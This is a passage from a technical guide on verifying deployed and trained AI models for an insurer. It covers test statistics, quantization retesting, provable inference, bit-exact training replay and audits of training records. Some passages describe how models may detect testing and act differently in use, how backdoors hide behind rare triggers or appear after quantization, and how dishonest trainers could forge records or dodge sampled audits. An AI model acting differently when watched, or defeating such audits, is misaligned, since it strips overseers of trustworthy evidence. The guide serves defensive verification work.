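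Luck also affects whether a model reaches a pass mark. Suppose the gate requires 80% on 500 questions, or 400 right answers, and a model's true accuracy is 78%. On average it will get 390 right, with a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.78 × 0.22), or about 9.3. The pass mark is about one standard deviation above the average, so the model will pass about 15.2% of the time.

If the insurer tests ten such models and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.848¹⁰, or about 81%. The candidates often come from the same training run and answer the same questions, so they tend to pass or fail together, and the chance is then between 15% and 81%. The record should list every candidate the insurer tested, because a reader who sees only the one that passed can't tell how many were tried before it.

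The insurer could also raise the pass mark to 416 correct answers, or 83.2%. A model with a true accuracy of 80% would reach that less than 5% of the time, and one at 78% only about 0.2% of the time. But a model at 82%, which deserves to pass, would fail about three times in four.

More questions would solve this problem. With 5,000, the insurer could set the pass mark at 81%. A model at 82% would then pass about 97% of the time, and one at 78% almost never. If writing 5,000 questions costs too much, the insurer can keep a second set of 500 and use it once, on the winner. That removes the advantage of ten tries, though a model at 78% would still have a 15% chance of passing at the 80% mark.

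### Testing again after merging or quantization

A test result applies only to the file that was tested, identified by its digest. The scores for e25d, the insurer's model before quantization, don't carry over to 03aa, the quantized version. Merged models also need their own tests, since the average of two models that both passed may fail. Safety tests in particular have to run on the released file, because an attack that Sharif cites makes a model look harmless until somebody quantizes it.

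Testing both files on the same questions shows how much accuracy the model lost in quantization. Suppose the full-precision model, e25d, gets 420 of 500 right and the quantized file, 03aa, gets 412. With a pass mark of 416, the full-precision model passes and the file that customers would use fails. The 1.6 percentage point gap looks small because two separate tests of this size would often differ by more than that by chance.

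The individual answers can be more informative. Suppose 16 answers changed, 12 from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. If quantization did no harm overall, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and 12 or more of the 16 would go from right to wrong only about 4% of the time. The insurer therefore has some evidence of a real loss.

Verma recommends counting both the answers that change from right to wrong and those that change from wrong to right, because the two can cancel out in the overall score. One experiment switched on prefix caching, which reuses earlier calculations for prompts that begin the same way. The wording of 34 to 47% of answers changed, and 1.1 to 2.0% of answers went from right to wrong, but the overall score barely changed. An insurer would want to know whether such answers all concerned the same kind of claim.

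### What a passed gate leaves open

A gate checks only the behaviour that someone thought to test. Tan and colleagues accept that their checks can't rule out a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a rare trigger sets off. If the trigger were one particular policy number, 500 ordinary questions would almost certainly not include it.

A model may also detect that it is being tested, and could then behave well but act differently with customers. Test letters often have tidy wording, invented names and no attachments, so running more tests of the same kind wouldn't help. The insurer can make tests harder to detect by using real letters with the names removed, in the same format and with the same tools as in daily use.

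Test results can also be compared with what happens after release. Suppose the tests put the failure rate at no more than 1%, and reviewers then find five failures in the first 100 real letters. If the true rate were 1%, five or more failures would occur about three times in a thousand, so the tests probably didn't represent real use. They may have been too easy, or the model may have behaved differently during testing.

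### Showing that the served model is the tested one

In the simplest check, the server computes the digests of the weights, tokenizer, prompt template and any adapter at startup, compares them with the list that passed the gate, and stops if any differ. It should hash the files while loading them, as in training. If the server also logs each start, the insurer can later work out which version produced a given letter.

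This may satisfy the insurer, but a customer has no reason to trust a log that the insurer controls. *AViD Workshop 2026* gives the example of an outside auditor who needs to know whether the running model is the one that third parties evaluated or a modified version. The workshop's participants gave this problem considerable attention, and the report describes it as solvable with current methods.

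One method is hardware attestation, which uses a processor containing a private key from its manufacturer. When the server starts, the processor computes a digest of the software, the software computes a digest of the weights, and the processor signs both. A customer can check the signature and compare the digests with those in the signed test result. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* announces joint research on related tools meant to protect model weights and users' data. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that attestation shifts trust to the chipmaker's keys and firmware, and that it works only on certain processors.

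A cryptographic proof doesn't depend on the chipmaker. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider prove that a particular model produced a reply. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fits only one set of weights. For each request, it records the intermediate numbers of the calculation and uses an error-correcting code to spread them over a longer table, so one wrong number changes a large part of the table. The provider commits to the table with a Merkle tree, then reveals entries at positions it can't choose. A provider that used other weights would almost certainly be caught, and the proof doesn't reveal the weights.

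The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, the prover handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100 processor. A proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes, and checking it takes 17 to 21 seconds without a graphics processor. The commitment takes 39 minutes to prepare and covers about 16 million requests. Proving takes 72 to 94 times as much processor time as running the model with vLLM, a widely used inference engine.

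This is still a large advance. VerInf, an earlier system, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). But the best speeds require batches of requests. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports 17 tokens per second for a single request, or about a minute for 1,024 tokens.

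At 2,000 letters a day, proofs of this size would take up about 38 gigabytes each day, more than the insurer's whole training corpus. The insurer could instead generate proofs for only 20 letters that an auditor picks at random after they are sent. If a different model wrote 10% of the letters, the sample would have an 88% chance of including at least one of them.

By default, FlashProve checks only one token per request, so checking one of the substituted letters may not reveal the switch. If the substitute model would have chosen the same token 80% of the time, the check would miss the switch 80% of the time. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but uses a looser standard than an exact match with the model's first choice.

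Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a competing system that checks the whole reply, including any random sampling, and compares it with FlashProve. Their tests used different models and processors, so the speeds are only a rough guide:

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model tested | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Proving speed on one processor | About 110 tokens per second | About 44 tokens per second for a 4,096-token text |
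| Proof size | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check on one core or thread | 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

Both systems prove a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, while ordinary servers use floating-point numbers and round as they go. FlashProve's version of Maverick chose a different most likely token from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If the differences were independent, a 100-token reply would match throughout less than once in a thousand tries, even at the 6.8% rate. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number version at every position, which is unsurprising given these rates.

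An honest provider therefore can't serve its usual model and later prove with an exact check that the replies came from it. It has to serve the whole-number version, which is a new model with its own digest and needs to go through the gate again. In Solberg's tests, such a conversion changed the most likely token at 13.7% of positions, though two other converted models stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics.

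Song proposes to avoid the conversion by proving random samples of the calculation the server actually ran. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half the work and still pass. Song's tests are also much smaller, and one proof for a 0.6-billion-parameter model took 450 seconds.

The insurer can't use FlashProve yet in any case. The prototype works only with models that use a subset of their parameters for each token, and the insurer's model uses all of them. Anthropic also describes it in the repository as an unmaintained research project, and the team doesn't promise that the paper, the formally checked protocol and the running code all match. Sable does handle models like the insurer's, but Solberg warns that its proofs would expose private weights after about 20,000 uses, which the insurer would reach in ten days at 2,000 letters a day.

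## Replaying the training run

The insurer's record of its continued pretraining lists the base model, the corpus, the code and the settings, and gives the digest of the resulting weights. The insurer can test whether the list is complete by replaying the run, which means training again from the same inputs and comparing the result with the saved checkpoint. If every bit matches, the record contains everything that determined the weights. Engineers can also use replay to find where a run went wrong, or to build a version of the model without a document they have to remove.

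Replaying a training run is similar to reproducible builds in ordinary software, where projects such as Debian want anyone who compiles the same source code to get exactly the same program. In *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, Hatta (2026) proposes the same standard for AI, but notes that disclosure alone won't achieve it. Even if a developer publishes all 17 components that the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework asks for, somebody who repeats the training may get different weights, mainly because of the way computers add numbers.

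### Why the same data and seed can give different weights

Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) illustrates the effect with a sum of three numbers:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

On the first line, 0.1 is too small to change any of the digits the computer keeps for 10²⁰, so it disappears. On the second line, the large numbers cancel before the computer adds 0.1.

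Suppose three documents contribute these numbers to the change in one weight. A single processor that adds them from left to right gets 0. If the insurer uses two processors and the second holds the last two documents, it adds those two numbers first, and the total is 0.1. Real differences are usually in the last digit, but every training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so two runs that differ by one digit drift further apart.

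The order of addition depends on the kernel as well as the number of processors. A kernel is a small program that runs an operation on a particular kind of processor, and different kernels group the same sum differently. The software often picks the kernel according to the shape of the batch, and a new version of a library may pick a different one. Some kernels use atomic adds, in which each of a processor's cores adds its share to the total as soon as it finishes, so the order can change between runs on the same machine. Thinking Machines Lab notes that producing an answer with a language model rarely requires atomic adds. Training is harder to repeat because a common kernel for the backward pass, the half of a training step that works out how to change the weights, uses them.

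*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists several reasons besides order that a replay on different hardware can give different results. Some processors calculate a × b + c in one operation and round once, while others round after multiplying and again after adding. Apple's graphics processors replace extremely small numbers with zero, but Nvidia's keep them by default. Random-number generators from different makers also produce different sequences from the same seed, or starting number.

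### From a fixed seed to identical weights

Two training runs with the same seed on the same kind of machine shuffle the data the same way and make the same random choices. Fixing the seed adds almost no overhead, but the resulting weights may be only similar, not identical. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide to the chipmaker's Primus training software, distinguishes such seeded runs from bit-exact ones. For bit-exact runs, Primus has a setting that forbids atomic adds, fixes the pattern in which processors combine their sums, and stops the software from choosing kernels by timing them. Even with this setting, AMD says, the owner generally has to keep the number of processors, the division of work among them and the library versions the same.

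The setting doesn't cover some kernels specific to DeepSeek-V4, a model that Primus can train. AMD trained a small version of the model twice, compared the losses, and traced the differences to two groups of kernels, both in the backward pass. The configuration that gave matching results, which AMD calls "a correctness harness, not a training recipe", needs so much memory that it works only for short texts.

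The insurer should therefore test its own setup before the 25-hour run. If each step covers 524,288 tokens, a step takes about 8 seconds on the insurer's eight processors, so it can train for 100 steps twice in under half an hour. It should then compare digests of the weights and the optimizer state from the two runs. This is a stricter test than AMD's, because two slightly different models can have the same printed loss.

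Bit-exact training on one setup is possible even for very large models. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao et al., 2026) cites Google's PaLM, whose engineers could resume from any checkpoint and get identical results, though they had to control the whole hardware and software stack tightly. But a setup doesn't last, and in ten years the insurer may be unable to find the same processors or a working driver for them. Replaying the run would then require training that gives identical results on different hardware.

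### OPEN-1B, a model that anyone can replay

Donaghy and colleagues released such a model, OPEN-1B, in September 2026. It has 1.61 billion parameters and was trained on 400 billion tokens using 48 Nvidia H100 processors. Its developer, Gensyn, has a commercial interest in the method because it is building a market for computing power and needs a way to check the work of suppliers it doesn't trust.

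The method starts with RepOps, Gensyn's library of operations that give identical results on ordinary processors and on Nvidia and Apple graphics processors. RepOps adds numbers in the same order on every machine, and always rounds the result of a multiplication before adding to it. It replaces extremely small numbers with zero on all machines because Apple's processors do so. It calculates each random number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence, so the 500th number is the same however many cores share the work.

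The replay must also use the same text in the same order. In an ordinary training program, each processor has its own queue and random-number generator, so adding a processor changes the batches. OPEN-1B instead defines a single stream of text for the whole run. One seeded generator chooses which source, such as web pages or code, supplies the next document. Other seeded generators shuffle the files within each source and the documents within each file. The program joins the documents and cuts the result into numbered windows of 4,097 tokens. It divides the windows among the processors only after numbering them. With 48 processors, the first takes windows 0, 48, 96 and so on. With 24, each takes twice as many, but the step as a whole uses the same windows.

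To replay one step, an auditor's computer loads the weights and optimizer state from before the step and does the work of all 48 processors in turn:

1. It calculates the gradients (the changes that the text suggests for each weight) for the first processor's share of the text and adds them up.
2. It does the same for the other seven processors in that machine, adding their totals in numerical order.
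3. It repeats this for the other five machines and combines the six results in the same pairs as the original cluster: 1 with 2, 3 with 4, those two sums with each other, and finally the sum of 5 and 6.
4. It updates the weights and compares the digest of the result with the published one.

An ordinary sum on one device would agree with the cluster's usual method to about one part in 100 billion, which is not close enough for the digests to match. Donaghy and colleagues therefore also had to replace the routine the cluster uses to combine its sums.

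A typical step took the cluster 28 seconds and would take a single H100 about 22 minutes. Replaying all 80,957 steps on one H100 would take about 3.7 years. Gensyn proposes that many people each replay a few steps, and has published a digest for every step and a checkpoint for every hundredth. To check step 150, a volunteer would have to start from the checkpoint at step 100 and replay every step up to and including 150.

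The replays reported so far are limited. Engineering problems interrupted the run, which Gensyn completed in seven segments. After each restart, the cluster repeated some steps, and the digests of those steps confirmed that the restart had worked. This is good evidence that the run can be repeated on its own hardware. Donaghy and colleagues don't report how many steps outsiders have replayed, or on which machines. They also describe RepOps as proprietary, so it matters how much of it an auditor can inspect.

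Even without computing digests, OPEN-1B trained 5.2 times more slowly than with ordinary PyTorch, the standard training software, on the full cluster and 6.8 times more slowly on a single machine. The actual run also computed digests at every step, which added about 6 seconds per step. It took 27.8 days of active training, compared with about four days for the same number of tokens at PyTorch's measured speed. The finished model averages 25.4 on a set of standard tests, against 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B, a similar model trained on ten times as much text.

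A matching replay doesn't show that the software is correct. In an earlier attempt at OPEN-1B, a faulty kernel gave zero gradients for part of the attention calculation. An auditor using the same kernel would have reproduced the fault exactly and reported a match.

### A 32-byte log entry

OPEN-1B can recalculate its order of documents from the seed. An owner with less specialised software can write the order down during training instead. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, describes a log with one entry per microbatch, the group of documents that a processor handles at once. Training usually adds up the gradients from several microbatches before it updates the weights. Each entry has 32 bytes:

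| Field | Bytes | Use in a replay |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier tag | 8 | Checks that the list of documents is the right one |
| Random seed | 8 | Recreates the random choices |
| Learning rate | 4 | Sets the size of the change to the weights |
| Optimizer step | 4 | Shows which update the microbatch belongs to |
| Microbatch length | 2 | Checks the size of the microbatch |
| Flags | 2 | Mark the last microbatch before an update |
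| Checksum | 4 | Reveals a damaged entry |

The program resets its random-number generators at every microbatch, so a replay can start at any saved checkpoint.

The entry has no room for the document identifiers, which go into a separate, larger file in the order of use. For a model with 2.8 billion parameters, X's log took up 0.65 megabytes and the list of identifiers 3.5 megabytes. Both files need a signature because the tag and the checksum are meant to catch accidental changes, and a determined forger could get around them.

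With microbatches of 32,768 tokens, the insurer's 6 billion tokens give about 183,000 entries, or 5.9 megabytes. If each identifier takes 8 bytes, the identifiers for 12 million documents add 96 megabytes. They should be random codes rather than claim numbers, since X warns that identifiers can reveal personal information.

The checkpoints are much larger. If the insurer stores its numbers at the same precision as OPEN-1B, each parameter needs 2 bytes for the weight and 8 for the optimizer's two running averages. One checkpoint then takes up 80 gigabytes. Ten checkpoints, one for each tenth of the run, take up 800 gigabytes.

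### Removing a document by replay

Suppose the insurer has to remove a customer's letter from its model, and the list shows that training first used the letter 70% of the way through. Earlier checkpoints can't have been influenced by it. The engineer can load the last of these checkpoints and resume training without the letter.

The whole run takes about 200 GPU-hours (hours of work for one graphics processor), so the last 30% takes about 60. The engineer then has to repeat the fine-tuning (about 2 GPU-hours) and the preference tuning (less than one), and quantize and test the model again. If the letter was also among the fine-tuning examples, she must remove it from those.

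In X's method, the program replaces the letter with a dummy text that doesn't count toward the loss. Deleting the letter without filling its place would move every later document forward and change every later batch. The program also adds up the losses of the documents in a microbatch instead of averaging them, because with an average, removing one of 65 letters would make each of the others count about 1.6% more.

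X tested the method on three models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, each on a single processor. For every deletion, X trained once with the letter's place blanked out and once on a copy of the data without the deleted text. The two runs produced weights and optimizer states that matched bit for bit. The runs shared most of their code, so the test couldn't reveal a mistake in the shared part.

The experiments also show that the method may save little time. When X removed a random 5% of the examples from the largest model's data, the replay took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run. One of the deleted examples came so early that the replay had to start from the beginning. If a person's m documents are spread at random over the run, the expected share to replay is about m/(m + 1), even with a checkpoint in the ideal place. Deleting a single letter requires replaying half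 the run on average, and deleting 20 letters requires replaying 95%, or about 190 of the insurer's 200 GPU-hours.

The insurer could therefore collect deletion requests and handle them together, because one nearly complete replay can serve hundreds of customers. It could also train on policies and regulations first and on customers' letters last. If the letters filled the last 30% of the run, no deletion would take more than about 60 GPU-hours of pretraining. Changing the order might affect what the model learns, so the insurer would have to compare test scores.

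The new model has no saved checkpoint to match, so the engineer can't tell from its digest whether the replay went right. She can first replay the same stretch with the letter included. If that reproduces the old weights, the setup is sound. This check doubles the computation.

The insurer must plan for all this before training, because it cannot add the log or the missing checkpoints afterwards. It must also delete the letter from backups and discard the later checkpoints, which still carry the letter's influence. X does not claim that a replay satisfies the law. A replay also does not remove near-copies of the letter, such as a reply that quotes it in full.

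### When the replay doesn't match

A mismatch can occur even when the record is true. The most useful clue to the cause is the step where the two runs first differ, so the insurer should save digests of the model during training. Computing a digest took 6 seconds for OPEN-1B, and at the same rate it would take 30 seconds for the insurer's model, which is five times as large. Each training step takes 8 seconds, so computing a digest at every step would be too slow, but computing one every 100 steps would add only about 4% to the training time.

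If the replay differs at the first digest, the likely causes are a wrong setting, different data or another software version. If it matches up to step 4,000 and differs at step 4,100, the engineer can replay those 100 steps twice on the same machine. If the two results differ, something in the setup still varies from run to run. If they match each other but not the record, she should look for an unrecorded restart, a change in the data or a hardware fault in the original run.

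Finding the faulty operation within a step is harder. ByteDance does this with a system called OpGuard, which Zhou and colleagues describe. OpGuard computes a short fingerprint of the numbers that enter and leave each main operation in the model, such as an attention block. It then lines up the fingerprints of two runs and reports the first that differs. Before comparing, it fixes the seeds, the data order, the choice of kernels and the order in which processors combine their sums. It deliberately does not fix the timing of parallel work, because correct code should give the same result whichever part finishes first.

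In one case, an alert went off after more than 3,000 steps of a training run on about a thousand processors. Engineers spent five days trying to diagnose the problem, without success. The cause was a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of several parallel operations finishes first. It had corrupted a few rows of the embedding table, and the loss first changed at step 3,081, by only 0.00001. With OpGuard, the diagnosis took about 15 minutes. The faulty kernel had been in PyTorch for seven years.

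A run with a fault like that may never replay exactly, even if the owner's record is complete and honest.

ByteDance's engineers used OpGuard on 20 such failures, and each time it led them to the faulty operation or the one after it. Some of the causes would also cause problems for a training record. In one case, resuming from a checkpoint overwrote the optimizer's step counter, and in another, a deterministic setting was off. The reported times somewhat overstate the time saved, because the OpGuard times are engineers' estimates of how long it took to read and confirm its result, while the manual times run from the opening of the ticket to the diagnosis.

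Exact comparison was important to these results. When Zhou and colleagues removed the controls and ignored differences below 0.001, the system found the exact operation in only 7 of the 20 cases.

Hardware can also be at fault. A separate mode of OpGuard found 21 machines that corrupted numbers during training even though they had passed the manufacturers' health checks. One failure appeared in a run on 1,024 machines but not in a replay on 512, because the replay left out the faulty machine. The insurer should therefore record which individual processors ran the training, as well as the processor model.

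### Reinforcement learning

Exact replay is harder when the model writes its own training text, as it does in reinforcement learning. Usually one program generates the model's attempts at a task and another trains on them, and the two use different kernels. Small numerical differences can change the text itself. Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen model the same prompt 1,000 times, always taking the most likely next token, and got 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. The answers differed because the server grouped the requests into batches of different sizes, which changed the order in which it added numbers. With kernels that add in the same order for any batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same.

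The mismatch can also harm training. In a Thinking Machines Lab experiment, the model's reward collapsed partway through when the two programs disagreed and nothing corrected for it. Training went smoothly when both gave bit-identical results, and also with a standard statistical correction.

vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* reports a public version of the exact approach. The developers of vLLM and of TorchTitan, a training program, checked every kernel the two programs use to run the model forwards until the results matched in every bit. They then trained Qwen3 1.7B on school mathematics problems. The model learned in fewer steps and reached a higher reward than without the matching kernels, but the run was 2.4 times slower. It was also a small demonstration on one machine, where the two programs took turns. Large runs usually let them work at the same time. Each program still has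 its own copy of the model's code, so a small change to either could break the match.

If the insurer starts using reinforcement learning, it can avoid part of this problem by replaying the training from the saved attempts and scores instead of regenerating them. But to show that the recorded model wrote those attempts, it would also have to reproduce the generation exactly.

### What exactness costs, and what to keep without it

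The reported slowdowns come from different tasks and machines, so they only indicate a range:

| Software | What is bit-exact | Times slower |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab's version of vLLM | Answers from an 8-billion-parameter model, for any batch size | 1.6 to 2.1 |
| vLLM with TorchTitan | Reinforcement learning on one machine | 2.4 |
| OPEN-1B, mostly 8-bit calculations | Training, on several kinds of hardware | 5.2 to 6.8 |
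| RepOps with 16-bit calculations | Training, on several kinds of hardware | 8.8 to 12.2 |

Training that gives identical results across hardware would increase the insurer's 200 GPU-hours to 1,000–1,400 with 8-bit calculations, or 1,800–2,400 with 16-bit ones. The 8-bit version needs less compute but may produce a model of different quality. By the end of training, OPEN-1B's loss differed by about 0.2 from that of a 16-bit PyTorch model with the same design and data.

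Bit-exact training on one setup should add much less training time. AMD says which of its settings slow training down but not by how much, so the insurer would have to measure the effect in its 100-step test. The fine-tuning and preference tuning together take only about 3 GPU-hours, so the insurer can make them bit-exact even if they then take several times as long. For the continued pretraining, it has to weigh the extra GPU-hours against how often it expects to replay the run.

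If exactly reproducible pretraining is too expensive, the insurer should still keep the log, the list of identifiers, the checkpoints with their optimizer state, the container image, the driver versions, the layout of the processors and the loss at every step, so that it can replay the run approximately. It should first repeat the same stretch of training several times from the same records to measure how much the resulting checkpoints differ, then check whether the recorded checkpoint falls within that range.

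An approximate replay would probably reveal a large mistake, such as a restart that skipped half the corpus, but it is much weaker against deliberate deception. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) cites research showing that a dishonest trainer can forge a record that passes when auditors check only that the weights are approximately equal. A few planted documents can be enough to give a model a backdoor, according to research that Donaghy and colleagues cite. The effect of those documents on the weights could fall within the normal drift between honest runs.

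The insurer can also make selected stretches of the run exactly replayable, for example by switching on the deterministic settings for the 100 steps after each of its ten checkpoints. Those 1,000 steps are about 9% of the run, so even at three times the usual GPU time they would add only about 35 GPU-hours. But an outsider who wants to spot-check random steps needs every step to be replayable, because a dishonest owner could train honestly only during the stretches it picked.

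## Proving the record to someone who does not trust the owner

When the insurer's own engineers replay a run, they know that the inputs are real, but an outsider doesn't. Suppose the insurer promised customers that it wouldn't train on their letters, trained on them anyway, and left them off the manifest. The signature on the false manifest would still verify. A contractor that does the insurer's fine-tuning could cheat similarly by skipping half the steps and signing a record of the full run.

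The insurer gave the contractor the data, so it can inspect everything when it checks the contractor's record. But a customer's lawyer who suspects the insurer can't expect to read 12 million documents about other people. Researchers have developed four ways to check a record: statistical tests on saved checkpoints, random replays, trusted hardware and zero-knowledge proofs. They differ mainly in what the checker gets to see.

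### Testing every segment of the run

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, introduced the term Proof-of-Training-Data for any procedure that lets a trainer convince a checker which data produced a set of weights. In their version, the owner hands over the data, the code, the settings and a series of checkpoints. The checker could repeat the whole run, but a government that did this for every model would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. Choi and colleagues therefore looked for tests that require little enough computation to apply to every segment, meaning the stretch of training between two checkpoints.

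They first take away the owner's freedom to choose the order of the data. An owner with that freedom can work backwards from the weights. It can write or rearrange documents so that training on them happens to lead from one checkpoint to the next, and then present those documents as the training data. To prevent this, the training program hashes every document, joins the digests with a number that the owner picks, and hashes the result:

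s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₙ) ∘ r)

Here H is the hash function, ∘ means joining end to end, and r is the owner's number. The seed s fixes the order of the documents and, for a model trained from scratch, the random starting weights. If the owner changes a comma in one document, the whole order changes. A forger who wants a document to push the weights in a particular direction has to write it without knowing when it will come up in training or what the weights will be by then. The insurer could replace the long string of digests with its corpus's Merkle root. The insurer doesn't need random starting weights, because it starts from a base model whose digest is already on record.

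The tests rely on a model being unusually good at predicting text it has just been trained on. Choi and colleagues measure this memorization as the average loss on a set of held-back documents minus the loss on the document in question. When they trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on 8.8 billion tokens, memorization of the text in a training segment was, on average, highest at the checkpoint immediately after that segment and then faded.

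Fabricated checkpoints lack this peak in memorization. An owner might secretly train on forbidden data, then join that run to an innocent one and present the checkpoints of both as a single run. The weights would jump abruptly at the join, and the later checkpoints would show no memorization of the data segments before it. The owner could smooth the jump by inserting averages of the two models, but those averages would fail the memorization test because training did not produce them.

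A related test puts an upper limit on how much of the listed data the owner left out. For each document, the checker computes how much memorization rose during the segment, then finds the value that a tenth of the held-back documents fall below. Listed documents that the owner never used should behave like held-back ones, so about 10% of them will also fall below that value. If only 2% of all listed documents do, the owner left out at most about a fifth of them. In the experiments, this limit separated honest segments from segments with as little as 5% of the data missing. A high limit doesn't prove that anything is missing, but the checker can use it to choose which segments to retrain.

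Secret additions are harder to find because the checker doesn't know which documents to test and can only look at how far the weights moved. When Choi and colleagues added 50% more text of the same kind to one segment, or 5% more from a different source (computer code), that segment stood out. An owner could drop some listed text to compensate, but the test for missing data might catch the omission.

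If the checker samples 1% of the data, the new tests take about 1.3% as much computing as the training, or 2.6 GPU-hours for the insurer's 200 GPU-hour run. Retraining suspicious segments requires more computing. The largest model in the experiments had about 1 billion parameters, though the memorization effect grew clearer with size. The effect was weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

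Choi and colleagues say that their tests can't detect copyright violations or planted backdoors, since both may need only a few documents. A thousand forbidden letters of 500 tokens each would be 0.008% of the insurer's corpus and would not visibly affect how far the weights move. An owner might also hide a jump by secretly lowering the learning rate. The method doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the data doesn't exist before training and so its order can't be fixed in advance.

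### Sealing the run and replaying a random part

An exact replay would expose even one forbidden letter, provided it covered the step in which the model saw that letter. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *REPLAYAUDIT*, describe a way to replay only part of a fine-tuning run without letting the trainer know in advance which part:

1. Before training, the client and the trainer publish a signed statement with the base model's digest, the settings and the Merkle root of the dataset.
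2. During training, the program records a digest for each step, linked to the one before, and regularly saves a complete checkpoint.
3. After the last step, the trainer seals the run with a value that commits it to every step record and to the final weights.
4. The auditor acknowledges the seal and waits for the next number from a public random beacon, a service that publishes unpredictable numbers at fixed times. That number and the seal together determine which steps to check.
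5. For each chosen step, the auditor loads the checkpoint before it, replays the training up to that step and compares every bit.

The auditor must draw the intervals to replay after the trainer seals the record, and the trainer must be allowed to seal the run only once. Suppose one of a run's 100 intervals is false and the auditor replays 45 of them. The trainer escapes detection 55% of the time, so if it could discard any seal whose draw included the false interval and make another, it would need fewer than two attempts on average to escape.

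Xia and colleagues tested the method on a 100-step fine-tuning run of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They planted three lies: a false loss at step 19, a false figure for the size of the weight change at step 35, and a skipped update at step 51. The auditor's program drew ten steps at random. At step 35 the record gave a change of zero, but the replay gave 0.085, and the audit stopped there after 145 seconds. The training had taken 363 seconds. Xia and colleagues also checked steps 19 and 51 deliberately and confirmed that replay exposes those lies.

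In a separate test, the trainer fabricated step 7 of a 20-step run instead of calculating it. The beacon selected steps 6, 7 and 13, and the auditor rejected step 7. This is evidence, from a model with only two layers, that the auditor can reject a fabricated step when it is selected. A draw of three steps includes any given step only 15% of the time, so the test doesn't show that a cheat would usually be caught.

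The results on exactness are more substantial. Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 steps on three models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and every bit matched. They trained only LoRA adapters, and the auditor used the same software and type of processor as the trainer. The deterministic settings slowed training of the 7-billion-parameter model by 13 to 50%, depending on text length, while record-keeping added less than 1%. The prototype generated its random numbers locally instead of using the public beacon. It compared each batch with its recorded digest but didn't check that the batch belonged to the signed dataset. An outsider would need to know that it did.

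When choosing which steps to check, the auditor can favour those where the loss or the weights changed unusually. In tests by Xia and colleagues, this reduced the audit time by 49% in one case and 67% in another when a dishonest trainer had quadrupled the learning rate at some steps. When the trainer had skipped updates, it increased the time by 38%, because the skipped steps didn't look unusual and the auditor checked others instead. They set the number of checks using their knowledge of which steps were false, which a real auditor wouldn't have. A dishonest trainer also records the figures that guide the selection, and can make them look ordinary.

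### How many intervals to replay

Suppose the auditor divides a run into N intervals, of which k are false, and replays s of them at random. The chance of replaying at least one false interval is

P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

where C(N, s) is the number of ways to choose s intervals from N. With 100 intervals, five of them false, and 45 replays, the chance of missing all five is (55 × 54 × 53 × 52 × 51) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96), or 4.6%. The auditor therefore finds at least one about 95% of the time. For the insurer's continued pretraining, the number of replays needed for a 95% chance is as follows:

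| False intervals out of 100 | Intervals to replay | GPU-hours out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 190 |
| 2 | 78 | 156 |
| 5 | 45 | 90 |
| 10 | 25 | 50 |
| 20 | 13 | 26 |

A cheat often needs to falsify only one interval because, as Xia and colleagues point out, later steps can be correct calculations from a corrupted checkpoint. The insurer could secretly train on the forbidden letters, insert the result as checkpoint 37, and do everything after that honestly. Only the interval ending at checkpoint 37 would fail a replay. The tests by Choi and colleagues help here because they cover every segment and would probably flag the jump to that checkpoint. The auditor could then replay the flagged interval as well as the random ones. If the insurer instead added a few forbidden letters to an otherwise honest interval, those tests would not detect it, and the chance of detection would be no better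 than in the first row of the table.

Shorter intervals help only against widespread cheating. If the auditor divides the run into 1,000 intervals and 50 are false, 57 replays are enough, which is 5.7% of the run instead of 45%. But if a cheat needs only one false interval, the auditor has to replay 950 of the 1,000. The insurer would also have to store 80 terabytes of checkpoints instead of 8.

Repeated audits are more likely to catch a false record. If an insurer released a model every month, each with one false interval, a single audit of ten intervals would miss the false one 90% of the time, but the chance that all 12 audits in a year would miss is only 28%. Whether that deters anyone depends on the penalty, and Xia and colleagues haven't tested a system that enforces one.

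At the insurer's scale, though, the auditor may not need to sample. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, a full replay of the continued pretraining costs $600, or $900 if the deterministic settings make it 50% slower. The fine-tuning takes about 2 GPU-hours. If an auditor is allowed to see the data, the insurer should pay for a full replay. Sampling matters for much larger runs, such as the supplier's 500,000 GPU-hours for the base model, where even the low-compute segment tests would take about 6,500 GPU-hours.

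### Hardware that vouches for the run

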